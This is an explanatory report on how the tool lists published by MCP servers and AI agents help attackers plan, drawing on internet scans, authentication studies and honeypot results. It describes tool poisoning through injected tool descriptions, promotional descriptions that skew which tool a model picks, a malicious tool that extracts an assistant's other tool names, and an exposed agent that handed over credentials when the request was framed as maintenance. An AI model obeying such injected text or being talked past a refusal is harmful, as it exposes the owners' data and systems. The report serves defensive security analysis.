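# How the tool lists that AI agents publish help attackers plan

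## What a tool list contains and who can read it

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as looking up a record, sending an email or changing a file. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a request for one of the program's functions, which developers call tools, and ordinary software carries out the request. The model has no built-in information about a particular company's tools, so the program must supply a description of each one, partly in plain English and partly in a format that software can check. Together, these descriptions make up the tool list.

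Developers gave models tools well before there was a standard way to do so. ChatGPT's plugins were one early method, and many companies wrote their own connections. In November 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over MCP, and an MCP client is the part of an AI application that connects to the server and passes its tools to the model. Agents that communicate with other agents over the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol publish a comparable file about their skills, called an Agent Card.

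A tool list exists so that a model can work out how to use an unfamiliar server. A person, including an attacker, can use the list in the same way. Reconnaissance is the gathering of information before an attack, and enumeration is the part of it that lists what a reachable system offers. Enumeration normally takes some effort, because the attacker has to send probes and interpret the replies. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems, includes "Tool Manifest Reconnaissance" because MCP servers give the same information to any client that connects. Evidence is needed to establish whether attackers read these lists and whether doing so makes their attacks work better.

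### How an agent finds and calls a tool

The client first sends the server a list request. The Model Context Protocol specification requires a server that offers tools to answer with those currently available to that client. The client then places the list, alongside the user's question, in the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it produces its next words. If a tool fits the question, the model replies with the tool's name and a value for each of its arguments. The client may then ask the user for permission. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The client then sends a call request, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. The client passes the result to the model, which writes an answer or requests another tool.

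Beretta, Carlock and Pease's *MCP Tools*, a guide from the software company Elastic, follows one such exchange through ten steps. A user asks for a summary of all security alerts on one computer. The model receives the question along with the names, descriptions and parameters of the available tools, and picks a tool that fetches alerts, with the computer's name as the argument. The server returns the raw alerts, and another call to the model turns them into a readable summary.

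The model receives the list from the client and never contacts the server itself. None of these steps requires a model, so a short script can request the list as well as an AI application can. The protocol's July 2026 revision made each request more self-contained by removing the opening handshake and sessions. Every request now includes its protocol version and identifies the client that sent it (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

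Each entry in the list has a name and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments that the tool takes and their types. The current draft of the specification makes a description optional, but *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found that every one had a name, a description and an input schema. About 65% of the descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% included any guidance on security. The notes on individual arguments were more informative, since 77% of them added some constraint, such as the form the input must take. A reader will therefore often learn more about a tool's rules from the schema than from the description.

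Authors can also attach annotations. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog lists four yes-or-no hints among them: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches an open world of outside systems. By default, a tool without hints counts as one that makes destructive changes and reaches outside systems. Annotations would help a stranger quickly pick out the dangerous tools, but only 325 of the 1,856 tools had any. They are also unreliable because a tool's code may not match its author's hints, so the specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server.

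### What a stranger could infer from three tools

Suppose that a small company sells tents online and runs a support agent that answers customers' emails. The company, its database and its tools are invented. The agent's tool list has three entries:

| Name | Description | Arguments in the input schema |
|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | Finds an order in the Larch database by order number or by the customer's email address. | `order_number` (six digits) or `email` (text) |
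| `issue_refund` | Refunds an order to the card that paid for it. Do not refund more than 100 euros without a manager. | `order_number` (six digits), `amount` (number), `reason` (text) |
| `send_email` | Sends an email from the support address. Use it to send customers their order details. | `to` (text), `subject` (text), `body` (text) |

The tool names in the first column show that this agent can look up customer records, move money and write to people outside the company. A stranger could tell from the names alone that it is a much better target than a support agent that only searches a page of frequently asked questions.

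The descriptions also reveal facts about the business: customer orders are kept in a system called Larch, an email address is enough to find someone's order, and refunds go back to the original card. An attacker who reads the refund detail can avoid wasting time on a plan to redirect refunds. The 100-euro rule is the most interesting line because it is an instruction to the model. That instruction may be the only thing enforcing the limit, or the server may also check the amount. A stranger can't tell which from the list, but now knows the question is worth investigating. Zavodchik, Fogel and Atias make this point in *The Other Side of the MCP Threat Conversation*, written for the security company Akamai, using a description that includes a warning to the model not to access administrators' records. An attacker who reads the warning learns where the sensitive data is and has grounds to suspect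 that the code relies on the model's cooperation to protect it.

A stranger can learn from the schemas what the server will accept. Order numbers have six digits, so anyone with a real one can guess at others. The `to` field takes any text, which suggests that the tool will send messages to addresses other than the customer's. The server may also check free-text fields loosely. According to Zavodchik and colleagues, developers often check a tool's arguments less strictly than input to an ordinary web service, because models phrase things loosely and strict checks would break the agent's work. The schema alone cannot show whether the tent company's developers do this.

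The combination of tools matters more than any single row. `find_order` returns private details, and `send_email` can send text to an outside address. Neither tool is alarming alone, and a support agent plausibly needs both. Together they could let customer data leave the company, and the agent that connects them routinely reads messages from strangers. A reviewer who approved the tools one at a time could easily miss this risk.

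Everything above is inference. The list does not show whether the tools work as described, whether the server requires a login to run them, whether an employee approves refunds, or how many customers are in the database. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) presents a method that works within these limits. It starts from the metadata of MCP tools, without access to the servers, and uses the tool descriptions to guess how data flows between tools and derive attack scenarios. A tester can check the scenarios after gaining further access. A tool list alone supports little more than specific guesses, though these take less effort to test than blind ones.

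Companies have long published reference documentation for their web services, and attackers have long read it. According to Zavodchik and colleagues, MCP descriptions differ in their purpose. Documentation for an ordinary service is written for developers, and the service runs just as well if its address is an unreadable string of characters. An MCP description is part of the working system because the model uses it to choose tools. The company therefore has a reason to spell out what each tool does and when to use it, and the clearer text helps an attacker's software as much as it helps the company's own agent. *MCP-38* also lists details that are published by mistake and that no agent needs: internal system names, sensitive values left in as examples, and version information that points to outdated components.

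### Reading a description and writing one

An attacker can read tool descriptions to learn about a target, as in the tent company's case, or write them to steer a model. Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model acts for the attacker. It is usually called tool poisoning when the text is in a tool's own name, description or schema.

An attacker who can write to a tool list can influence the model because the client passes the list's text to it. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that agent frameworks, the software libraries from which developers build agents, copy tool descriptions, notes on arguments and the results of calls into the model's context word for word and without validation. The description reaches the model while it plans, the argument notes while it fills in values, and the result once the tool has run. *Jumping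 the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that descriptions enter the context when the client connects, so a malicious one can influence the model before anybody has called its tool. Requiring users to approve each call therefore does not stop this.

A description can influence which tool a model chooses without containing a hidden command. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) offered models a choice between a tool and a copy of it with an edited description. The promotional edits urged the model to call the tool whenever possible and claimed that it was actively maintained and had many users. With the edits combined, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited copy in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the size of the effect may well differ in current ones. But the mechanism does not depend on a flaw in one model,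 because models need descriptions to choose tools.

An attacker often needs to read the victim's tool list before writing a poisoned description, because the description works through tools that the victim already has. If an attacker persuades the tent company to install a new tool, that tool cannot open the order database itself. But if the attacker knows that the agent also holds `find_order` and `send_email`, the description can refer to them by name and match their arguments. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to write something vague and hope that the model finds suitable tools. Impersonation also requires knowing the names of the victim's tools. Beretta and colleagues describe attackers who give a malicious tool the same name as a legitimate one, or nearly the same, so that the model picks the wrong one.

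An attacker does not always need to read the tool list. In its demonstration, Trail of Bits told the model to alter any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) that it produced. This required knowing only that users of coding assistants ask for such commands. Some tools are also so common that an attacker can guess them. Reading the list should matter most when the victim's tools are unusual, as a company's internal tools tend to be.

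### Four ways to learn an agent's tools

An attacker can come by the list in at least four ways:

1. An open MCP server answers anyone who connects, since, as PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* explains, it is a web API that accepts requests from any client and not only from AI assistants.
2. The documentation, source code or configuration of the agent is public, a case that MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* covers.
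3. The agent names its tools when somebody in the conversation asks.
4. A malicious tool collects the list from inside, as Beretta and colleagues showed with a supposed code formatter that got GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to hand over the names of its other tools.

These methods do not all produce the same list. An open server returns exact schemas for its own tools, but an agent often connects to several servers at once, and no single server has the full list. Asking the agent, or planting a tool beside the others, can expose the full set, but the descriptions are in the model's wording and may be incomplete or wrong. Public code gives exact details of the published version, which the company may have changed since.

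### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Whether a tool list is open to strangers depends on two checks that people often confuse: authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which decides what that caller may do. The authorization pages of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) give each check its own error code for web connections, though a server's operator may leave these rules out. Under the rules, a server answers an invalid or expired login token with code 401, and it should answer a valid token that lacks the necessary permission with code 403.

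Suppose the tent company lets customers' own AI assistants connect to its server, and a customer logs in. The login authenticates the customer, but the server still has to decide whether customers may use `issue_refund` and whether this customer may see the order whose number was passed as an argument. A server that checks only the login will let any customer see anyone's order. Zavodchik and colleagues find this danger greatest where one server holds the data of many client companies and takes the account identifier as an argument, because the agent, or whoever is manipulating it, can supply a different identifier. They advise developers to derive the account from the login and leave the identifier out of the schema, which prevents that substitution and also removes a clue for attackers from the tool list.

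Listing a tool and calling it are separate requests, and a server can apply different rules to each. The protocol lets a server shorten the list according to the caller's permissions. But a server might, in the words of PortSwigger, "hide a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it". Anyone who learns the tool's name from the documentation or from an agent that reveals it can then call the tool. A server can also show every tool to everyone but refuse all calls without a login. If the checks on calls work, that server leaks no customer data. A stranger can still read the list, including the refund rule and the name of the database, and use that information elsewhere, for instance in an email to the company's own agent, which has permission to make the calls.

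### The MITRE ATLAS classification

Defenders have a standard label for this kind of information gathering, *Discover AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0084). MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, added it in September 2025 to *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. The entry describes attackers who open an agent's dashboard or configuration files, or ask the agent what tools it has, and use what they learn to help with targeting. Four narrower entries under it cover the data sources an agent can consult, its tools, the events that trigger it and, since March 2026, the chains of function calls that lead from a user's input to code execution.

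MITRE's *Tool Definitions* (AML.T0084.001) gives two reasons why an attacker would want to know an agent's tools. The tools show what actions an attacker could carry out through the agent and what further resources the agent can reach, such as Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint file stores. They also reveal ways of getting data out, such as sending email. An attacker who can compare agents on these points can pick the ones that offer "the greatest value or opportunity for attack". The tent company's agent would give an attacker a way to send email, but what it holds would be of rather little value.

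The catalogue lists reading a tool list and altering it as separate techniques. Altering a tool's description or parameters to control an agent is AML.T0110, which MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* treats mainly as a way for an intruder to keep a foothold. The catalogue also links reconnaissance directly to prompt injection. Its entry on planting malicious text through public-facing applications, such as email and ticketing systems, notes that attackers may first discover an agent's configuration to refine their targeting.

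MITRE grades the theft of data through an agent's tools "Realized" but the discovery of tool definitions only "Demonstrated", so its catalogue is not evidence that attackers routinely read tool lists. The text of AML.T0084 mentions dashboards, files and questions to the agent, but not the route that *MCP-38* singles out, which is a plain list request to an open server.

OpenClaw, an AI agent project, publishes its own threat model on the ATLAS pattern. Under *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, it lists the risk that an attacker asks the agent what tools it has, records no specific measure against this, and rates the remaining risk as low. That rating is defensible for an agent whose standard tools anyone can look up, because the answer tells an attacker little new. It doesn't apply well to a company whose agent has tools that nobody outside has seen.

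## Internet scans: what open MCP servers tell a stranger

Anyone can send a list request to an MCP server on the public internet, and in 2026 two security companies did so at scale. Censys, which scans the internet for reachable systems, counted the servers that answered and sorted them by what their tools appeared to do. Wiz, which protects companies' cloud systems, also called some of the tools to see whether they returned anything. The two studies show that a stranger can collect thousands of tool lists, but that most of them do not lead to anything sensitive.

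### The Censys scan of April 2026

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a probe that connects to an address, completes the opening handshake that MCP used at the time, and requests a list of what the server offers. The probe recorded tool names and descriptions, resources (pieces of data such as files), and prompts (templates for instructing a model). Censys never called a tool, so its results cover only what a stranger could learn by reading.

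Censys began scanning on April 24, 2026, and four days later it had found 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 internet addresses in 56 countries. The busiest address hosted 177 services. Of all the services found, 11,379 offered at least one tool, and the other 1,141 completed the handshake but listed nothing. By May 6 the total had passed 21,000, though much of that increase probably came from the new scanner finding servers that already existed. The published analysis uses the April data.

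To work out what the servers were for, Censys matched their tool names against a large set of text patterns:

| Category | Services | Notable group within it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and knowledge | 1,776 | 1,056 offer database queries |
| Infrastructure | 1,549 | 687 offer system control, such as running commands |
| Content and media | 523 | 388 collect or search news |
| Business operations | 504 | 43 manage customer and sales records |
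| Finance | 485 | 9 process payments |
| Commerce | 448 | 356 run online shops |
| Communication | 246 | 145 handle email, texts and notifications |
| AI and agents | 128 | all 128 coordinate other agents |
| Security | 41 | 31 offer tools for attacks or penetration tests |

Censys also counted 322 civic and government services and 41 in healthcare. A service could match several categories, but the category counts add up to only 6,063, so more than half of the services matched none.

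Many of the 1,056 database services listed a tool that runs any query the caller writes. The 687 system-control services were more varied, and included process management and remote control of a whole desktop. Only about 90 services had a tool with an unmistakable name such as `run_command` or `execute_command`. One server, apparently on somebody's personal laptop, listed tools for running shell commands and reading the clipboard.

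Censys also compared the services' full sets of tool names and found that 5,336 services shared their set with at least one other service, while 6,043 had a set that no other service had. An attacker could least easily guess the tools of those 6,043, though a set can be unique because a company built it for its own systems or because a hobbyist wrote it quickly.

### From a readable list to a working tool

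A listed tool may not work, and the only way to find out is to call it. Censys points out that some of the servers may be dummy deployments, or may ask for a personal token when somebody calls a tool.

According to Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, MCP is present in 80% of cloud environments, and about one in six of those environments exposes at least one MCP server to the internet. About 70% of the exposed servers returned their full tool list to an anonymous caller. About 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system behind the server, such as a production database or an internal mailbox.

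Of every 100 exposed servers, about 70 give a stranger the full tool list and about 42 return real data. A caller needs a tool's name and arguments to use it, so those 42 are presumably among the 70. That would leave 28 that showed Wiz their tools but returned no real data. Only about 10 of the 100 lead to a sensitive system, so at least 32 of the 42 that return data do not. Some of those are open on purpose, since a company may want any AI assistant to search its public documentation.

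About one in seven of the 70 readable servers leads to a sensitive backend. An attacker looking for personal data can use the tool lists to skip the weather and news servers and start with those whose tools mention customers or payroll. The low share of sensitive servers makes the lists more useful for planning, because an attacker without them would have to try every server.

These shares could understate the danger because Wiz, to avoid causing damage, did not call any tool that creates, changes or deletes records. A server that returned no data could still let a stranger delete an account. Wiz saw write and delete tools for customer records and for the systems that control employees' access, and a tool on a team-management platform that sends a text or email to a whole group.

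Wiz doesn't report how many servers its percentages are based on, so it's hard to judge how reliable the 10% is. The figure also shouldn't be applied to Censys's 12,520 services, because Wiz looked at cloud environments, while Censys scanned the whole internet, where hobby projects and abandoned tests may well be more common.

Some of the open servers belonged to Fortune 500 companies. One returned a named person's retirement-account balance without requiring a login. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker, where a search returned 47 critical security problems. A business-intelligence platform offered a tool for running database queries alongside tools for looking up which databases and columns existed, so a stranger could learn from its tool list how to find data and retrieve it.

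Such servers are dangerous because they hold their own credentials for the system behind them. The company may have allowed only the MCP server to connect to its database, but if the server accepts requests from anyone, it uses its stored password to carry them out. Wiz notes that the database then receives a well-formed request from an authorized source, with no failed login to set off an alarm.

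### Why MCP differs from an ordinary open interface

Companies were leaving databases and web services open to the internet long before MCP. Wiz argues that an open MCP server is easier to exploit than those are.

MCP includes a request that lists a server's tools, so a server provides its own documentation by default. Developers of an ordinary web interface can choose not to publish a specification. If the developer of an MCP server forgets to add a login, a stranger can therefore read the descriptions of its tools as well as connect to it.

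Every MCP server also follows the same protocol, so one generic client can talk to all of them. Censys, for example, used a single probe to collect tool lists from more than 11,000 services with unrelated owners. Surveying that many custom interfaces would mean working out how to send requests to each one. Wiz concedes that AI-assisted scanning is narrowing this difference, because a model can do some of that work.

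Wiz's remaining reason applies to fewer servers. Some of them offer, as a tool, a language-model agent with access to the server's command shell. Each request to the agent is a prompt, and the only safeguard is that the model may refuse it. One such agent refused when Wiz asked directly for credentials, but returned them when the request looked like routine maintenance. The tool list is a poor guide for an attacker here, because a single entry with a harmless description can cover everything the agent can do.

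PortSwigger says an MCP server has the same vulnerabilities as any other web API. This is compatible with Wiz's argument, which is more about the effort needed to find and understand a target than about the target's flaws.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces the openness of these servers to MCP's origins as a way of connecting programs on one computer, where the operating system kept strangers out. MCP added network connections later, and the standard developer kits do not require a login for them. Padilla compares this to the early history of Elasticsearch and Redis, two data-storage programs that also accepted network connections without a password by default.

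### How large a share of servers is open

Censys could only count servers that answered, so its study doesn't show what share of servers are open. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University and Central South University in China, counted both open and protected servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 exposed their tools with no authentication. The rest used OAuth, a standard way of logging in through an outside service, or a fixed token or key.

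Other counts differ a good deal. In one scan in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 464 live servers, 106 of which exposed tools that a caller could use without a credential. The most recent figure comes from *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), which reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers were open. It is a post on a personal engineering blog, so its figure deserves less weight than the academic measurement.

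| Study | Servers | Share open | Meaning of "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 41% | The server exposes its tools without authentication |
| Wiz | not given | about 70% | An anonymous caller gets the full list |
| Padilla | 464 | 23% | A caller can use tools without a credential |
| Aleinikov | 8,774 | 53% | The server has no authentication |

The figures differ partly because the researchers define "open" differently. If a server shows its tool list to everyone but refuses anonymous calls, Wiz would count it as open and Padilla would not. The researchers also found their servers in different places. Padilla reports that 91.8% of the 414 servers tested in depth lacked OAuth, but these were not necessarily all open, because a server without OAuth may still require a key.

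Padilla also reports 687 tools that run shell commands without authentication, the same as the number of system-control services in Censys's study. Padilla counted tools on 640 servers and Censys counted services among 12,520, so identical totals would be an unlikely coincidence. It is safer not to treat Padilla's figure as independent confirmation.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers more closely. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. The exception was a customer-records server that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone could query its more than 5,000 records, which included names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Wiz likewise described many harmless servers and a few serious exposures.

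A collected list of targets also goes out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 had disappeared by July 24. Only 9 of the 41 servers with the most severe ratings were gone. That group is small, but the difference suggests that turnover protects experimental servers more than it protects the ones an attacker would most want to find.

Earlier scans found far fewer open servers. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports 492 in July 2025 and 1,467 a few months later, counting only servers that had neither a login nor encryption. Cruz's *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?* reports that the security-ratings company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 in December 2025. Bitsight tested only addresses that already showed signs of hosting MCP, and only at three standard locations on each. MCP has certainly spread since then, but some of the increase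 to Censys's 12,520 comes from better searching, so these totals can't be combined into a growth curve.

### The dispute over protocol versions

Censys and Wiz disagree about which version of MCP most open servers use. Of the services Censys found, 89.4% used the version of March 26, 2025, and 8.3% used the original, from November 5, 2024. Nearly all the servers Wiz found used the original.

The two populations may differ, or the scanners may have requested different protocol versions during the handshake. Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) requires a server to reply with the version the client proposes if it supports that version. A server that supports several versions will therefore appear older or newer depending on which one the scanner requests. Bitsight's published probe requested the 2024 version. If Wiz did the same and Censys requested the March 2025 version, they could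 have scanned identical servers and reported opposite results.

The disagreement matters because Wiz partly blames the missing logins on old software. MCP had no authentication rules until March 2025, and Wiz argues that most of the open servers predate them. By Censys's figures, about nine in ten open servers accepted a protocol version that included those rules but still required no login. Updating the software would not have closed them, because the rules are optional. The same revision introduced annotations, so the versions in use also affect how much annotations could help a stranger.

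Both versions are now old. Censys described the March 2025 version as the latest stable one, but Zhou and colleagues list revisions from June and November 2025, and the Model Context Protocol documentation dates the current version July 28, 2026. The current version removes the handshake, which should make future scans easier to interpret, though a scanner that still relies on the handshake may miss servers that support only that version.

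### Names, keywords and unreliable scanners

Censys categorized services by their tools' names, which are weak evidence of what the tools do. The count of 687 system-control services could include broken or unfinished tools, and it would miss a dangerous tool with a harmless-sounding name. Censys found one server, apparently a demonstration of malicious techniques, with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained an instruction for the model to read private files, which the tool's name would not reveal.

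Keyword matching on a larger collection shows the same weakness. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes an index of 74,101 MCP servers that had captured tools for 33,222 of them. Its detector looks for words that suggest risky permissions, and it flagged nothing on 27,352 of those 33,222 servers, or 82%. Schipper interprets this as an absence of keyword matches, not as evidence that the servers are safe.

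Automatic security scanners examine more than names, but their results are also inconclusive. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 MCP servers from public code and got more than 37,000 running well enough to test. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample checked by hand were correct, and different scanners gave inconsistent results. Schipper's scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. These results differ so widely that a reported share of "risky" MCP servers reflects the scanner more than the servers.

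Language models have had similar trouble when they review the code. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities in a sweep of about 19,000 MCP servers, and a second agent cut these to just over 15,000. The researchers then gave 2,287 of the remaining reports to an agent based on a different model. It accepted only 438, and those still needed human review.

Scanners also miss real threats. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two open-source scanners on 120 servers built to be malicious and found both of limited use. Those tools are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

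The Censys categories are therefore a reasonable guide to what operators chose to advertise, but a poor estimate of how many servers a stranger could take over. An attacker who sorts targets by name will make the same mistakes, but can correct them by calling the tools. Censys would not do this, and Wiz did it only where it seemed safe.

### Finding servers without a scan

A stranger can find MCP servers without scanning the internet, because public registries list them. OX Security analyzed 15,465 registry entries, which pointed to 5,095 different hostnames, the internet names used to reach servers. OX puts the number of registries at five in *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), while Muncaster (2026) names three in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Two-thirds of the entries shared a hostname with another entry, which is another reason to be careful with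 large totals.

OX looked at where the servers were and who controlled them, but did not measure how many were open. It found that 15.6% of the hostnames were outside the United States, and another 0.45% ran through services that people use to make a personal computer reachable from the internet. A further 2.3% no longer led anywhere. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

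Anyone who buys one of the expired domains takes over the identity of an established server and receives requests from any agent still set up to use it. The buyer can then write the tool list those agents read, instead of only reading what a server publishes. OX also warns that a remote server may run code that differs from its public repository, so a user who reviews the repository still can't be sure what the tools do.

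### Decoys in the results

Some of the servers scanners find are honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do to them. The Bitsight scan that found roughly 1,000 genuine open servers also found more than 1,100 apparent decoys. These were easy to recognize because all those Bitsight sampled gave the same session identifier, had hundreds of open ports, and returned no valid data when Bitsight tried to start an MCP connection.

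Decoys that crude would probably have failed Censys's handshake too. A better decoy would pass, list some plausible tools and be counted in the totals. Censys describes a server that appeared on 18 hosts, with a name that suggested a large company's production system. It offered database settings and what looked like API keys. None of the data appeared genuine, and Censys concluded that the server was most likely a honeypot or a deliberate fake. The 12,520 services must include other decoys that nobody has spotted, and these are likely to be concentrated among the database and command-running tools, which attract attackers most.

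An attacker reading the same lists faces the same uncertainty and has more to lose from a wrong guess. A tempting tool may belong to a careless company, or to a researcher who records every request and notes whether the visitor asked for the tool list first.

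## Honeypots: whether attackers read the list before they act

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so its operator can treat almost every request as a probe. An MCP honeypot also records the order in which a visitor acts: finding the address, completing the handshake, requesting the tool list and calling a tool. A visitor who stops at the handshake has learned only that an MCP server is there. One who requests the list and then calls a tool by its exact name has probably used the list, unless the name was easy to guess.

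### Discovery without attacks

By early November 2025 GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, had run three kinds of MCP decoy. One needed no login and was meant to catch background scanning. Another asked for an API key, a password that programs use, to spot visitors trying out keys. The third imitated a developer's server with a key left in view, to see whether anyone would use it.

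Scanners found every decoy within days, and then activity levelled off. The decoys received the same one-off probes as any machine on the internet, and GreyNoise recorded no attack designed for MCP. Its wider monitoring, however, showed a growing number of scanners looking for MCP servers. GreyNoise concluded that attackers had noticed these servers but were not yet pursuing them.

The decoys tested only some of the ways an attacker might find a target. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) points out that none of them had its code on GitHub, where an attacker could study a server before connecting to it. Reading a tool list is also an ordinary use of the protocol, so a count of attack payloads would miss a visitor who read the list and left. GreyNoise's description of the visits as one-off scans suggests few visitors did this, but its summary gives no count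 of list requests.

The evidence changed within about two months. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a honeypot that the security company Pillar ran for 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. It imitated common mistakes in setting up AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions. Much of the report concerns a marketplace that resold access to other people's language models. The marketplace's operators tested exposed model servers an average of two to eight hours after public scanning activity, so they probably watched the results of public scans or ran their own.

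Attackers in a separate campaign looked for MCP servers. By late January, this reconnaissance made up 60% of the attack traffic. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between it and the marketplace. They interpret the reconnaissance as preparation for lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one compromised system to reach others inside the same company.

That interpretation goes further than the evidence Pillar published. Pillar doesn't report whether the visitors requested a tool list or called a tool. The 60% also describes traffic at the end of the period, not all 35,000 sessions, and one busy operator could have produced most of it. Pillar's result therefore shows much more interest in MCP than GreyNoise found, but it doesn't show an attack that used a tool list.

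### Attackers who had read the source code

Pillar ran another decoy that January, and its visitors had a different way of learning what a target could do. In *Caught in the Wild*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) imitated the gateway of Clawdbot, a self-hosted agent later renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw. Owners' devices control the agent through this program. It uses its own protocol instead of MCP, and until late January it required no login by default.

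The first probes arrived within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more capable ones ignored the model and sent commands straight to the gateway. Fogel and Cohen compared these commands with Clawdbot's public source code and concluded that the attackers had read it. The commands for reading conversations, listing paired devices and checking messaging channels, among others, matched real functions in the code.

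This is good evidence that an attacker can plan without a tool list. Anyone can download an open-source agent's code and see which commands it accepts, and these attackers got their commands that way. But the code doesn't show what a particular owner has connected to the agent, so they still had to query the gateway to find out whether the victim was worth attacking. Requests to list connected machines made up 16% of the traffic.

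Fogel and Cohen describe three phases in order: confirming that the target is real, listing what it has, and then stealing data or running commands. The one full session they publish is less orderly. The visitor listed the agents and conversations, requested the configuration, which holds the owner's keys, and only then asked about models, skills and scheduled jobs. An attacker choosing each step based on the last answer would probably have acted differently. The session looks more like a script running through a fixed checklist.

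Other visitors knew much less about the gateway. One source tried to run commands through a function that the gateway doesn't have, in a message format it doesn't use. These attempts contradict Fogel and Cohen's statement that every command the attackers tried exists in the code. The two researchers suspect that the source used a toolkit written to exploit a different program, with Clawdbot's file locations added. Other requests were general queries about the gateway's capabilities or methods, the closest this traffic came to a request for a tool list.

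The sample is small. Seven addresses account for all the traffic that Fogel and Cohen break down, and one of them sent 67% of it. The results show that attackers with detailed product knowledge exist, but not how common they are.

### A handshake with no server behind it

An experiment documented in April 2026 suggests that some visitors had little interest in tools. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes how an investigator disguised a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, as a powerful private AI server. According to AppSec Adventures' *LLMjacking* (2026), the decoy appeared to offer MCP tools as well as language models. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected systems, found it within three hours. It received 113,000 requests in a month, and 23% of the traffic was aimed at discovering or exploiting its AI capabilities. The attackers wanted free use of a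 model for jobs that included writing erotic novels and processing social media data, and they did not try to run code or take over the machine.

By July, MCP had become a routine part of internet scanning. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026), published on the SANS Internet Storm Center, which carries reports of attack activity, examined 14 days of logs from a small web host. The host ran a few low-traffic websites. It was not a decoy and had no MCP server, yet 49 different addresses sent it valid MCP handshakes, more than sent any other category of probe in the logs.

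The senders were using software that implemented MCP. Each of these probes contained a correctly formed opening message and a real protocol version, whereas a simple scanner only requests a page and checks whether it exists. Scanners also looked for the configuration files of AI coding assistants, which can list the MCP servers that a developer uses and sometimes include keys. An attacker who obtained these files could contact the servers without scanning for them. Probes for AI systems and their files made up only about 200 requests in total, a small part of the traffic.

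Santander Pelaez expects the scanners to request a server's tools once it answers the handshake. This is sensible, since the handshake has little other purpose, but the host had no MCP server, so the prediction is untested. It is also unclear from the logs which scanners belonged to attackers and which to researchers. Santander Pelaez reasonably argues that 49 addresses are too many for one researcher, but Censys and several other groups were surveying MCP servers in 2026 with much the same handshake, so some of the 49 may have been theirs.

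### The decoy that attackers used

Between May and July 2026, unnamed researchers ran an MCP server that answered the handshake and required no login. OffSeq, a threat-intelligence site, carries a summary of the results:

| Stage | Sources |
|---|---|
| Reached the decoy | about 1,000 |
| Spoke MCP | 596 |
| Requested the tool list | not given |
| Went on to exploit the decoy | 24 |

The 24 sources were 4% of those that communicated over MCP. They ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and made 248 lookups in a secrets store, which holds passwords and keys. Nineteen looked for credentials, and four tried to break out of the container, the sealed-off environment in which the server appeared to run. Somebody later used three stolen credentials against a live Amazon Web Services account, in two cases to run language models at the account holder's expense.

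Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. The 877 probably covers July alone, because the three types of call add up to 1,131. With only 24 active sources, a few persistent visitors could account for most of the increase, so it isn't a reliable measure of how fast such attacks are growing in general.

The secrets-store lookups are the best sign that these attackers had read the tool list. An attacker who hadn't read it might still try a shell command or a file read, because tools for both are common. A tool that looks up secrets is harder to guess, and its name and arguments vary between servers. The summary lists these lookups separately from the shell commands, which suggests the decoy had a dedicated tool for them. If so, the attackers most likely got its name from the list.

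The missing figure in the third row matters most here. The other 572 sources that used MCP may have left after the handshake, read the tools and decided the server was not worth attacking, or saved the list for later. Each possibility would imply something different about how useful a tool list is to an attacker.

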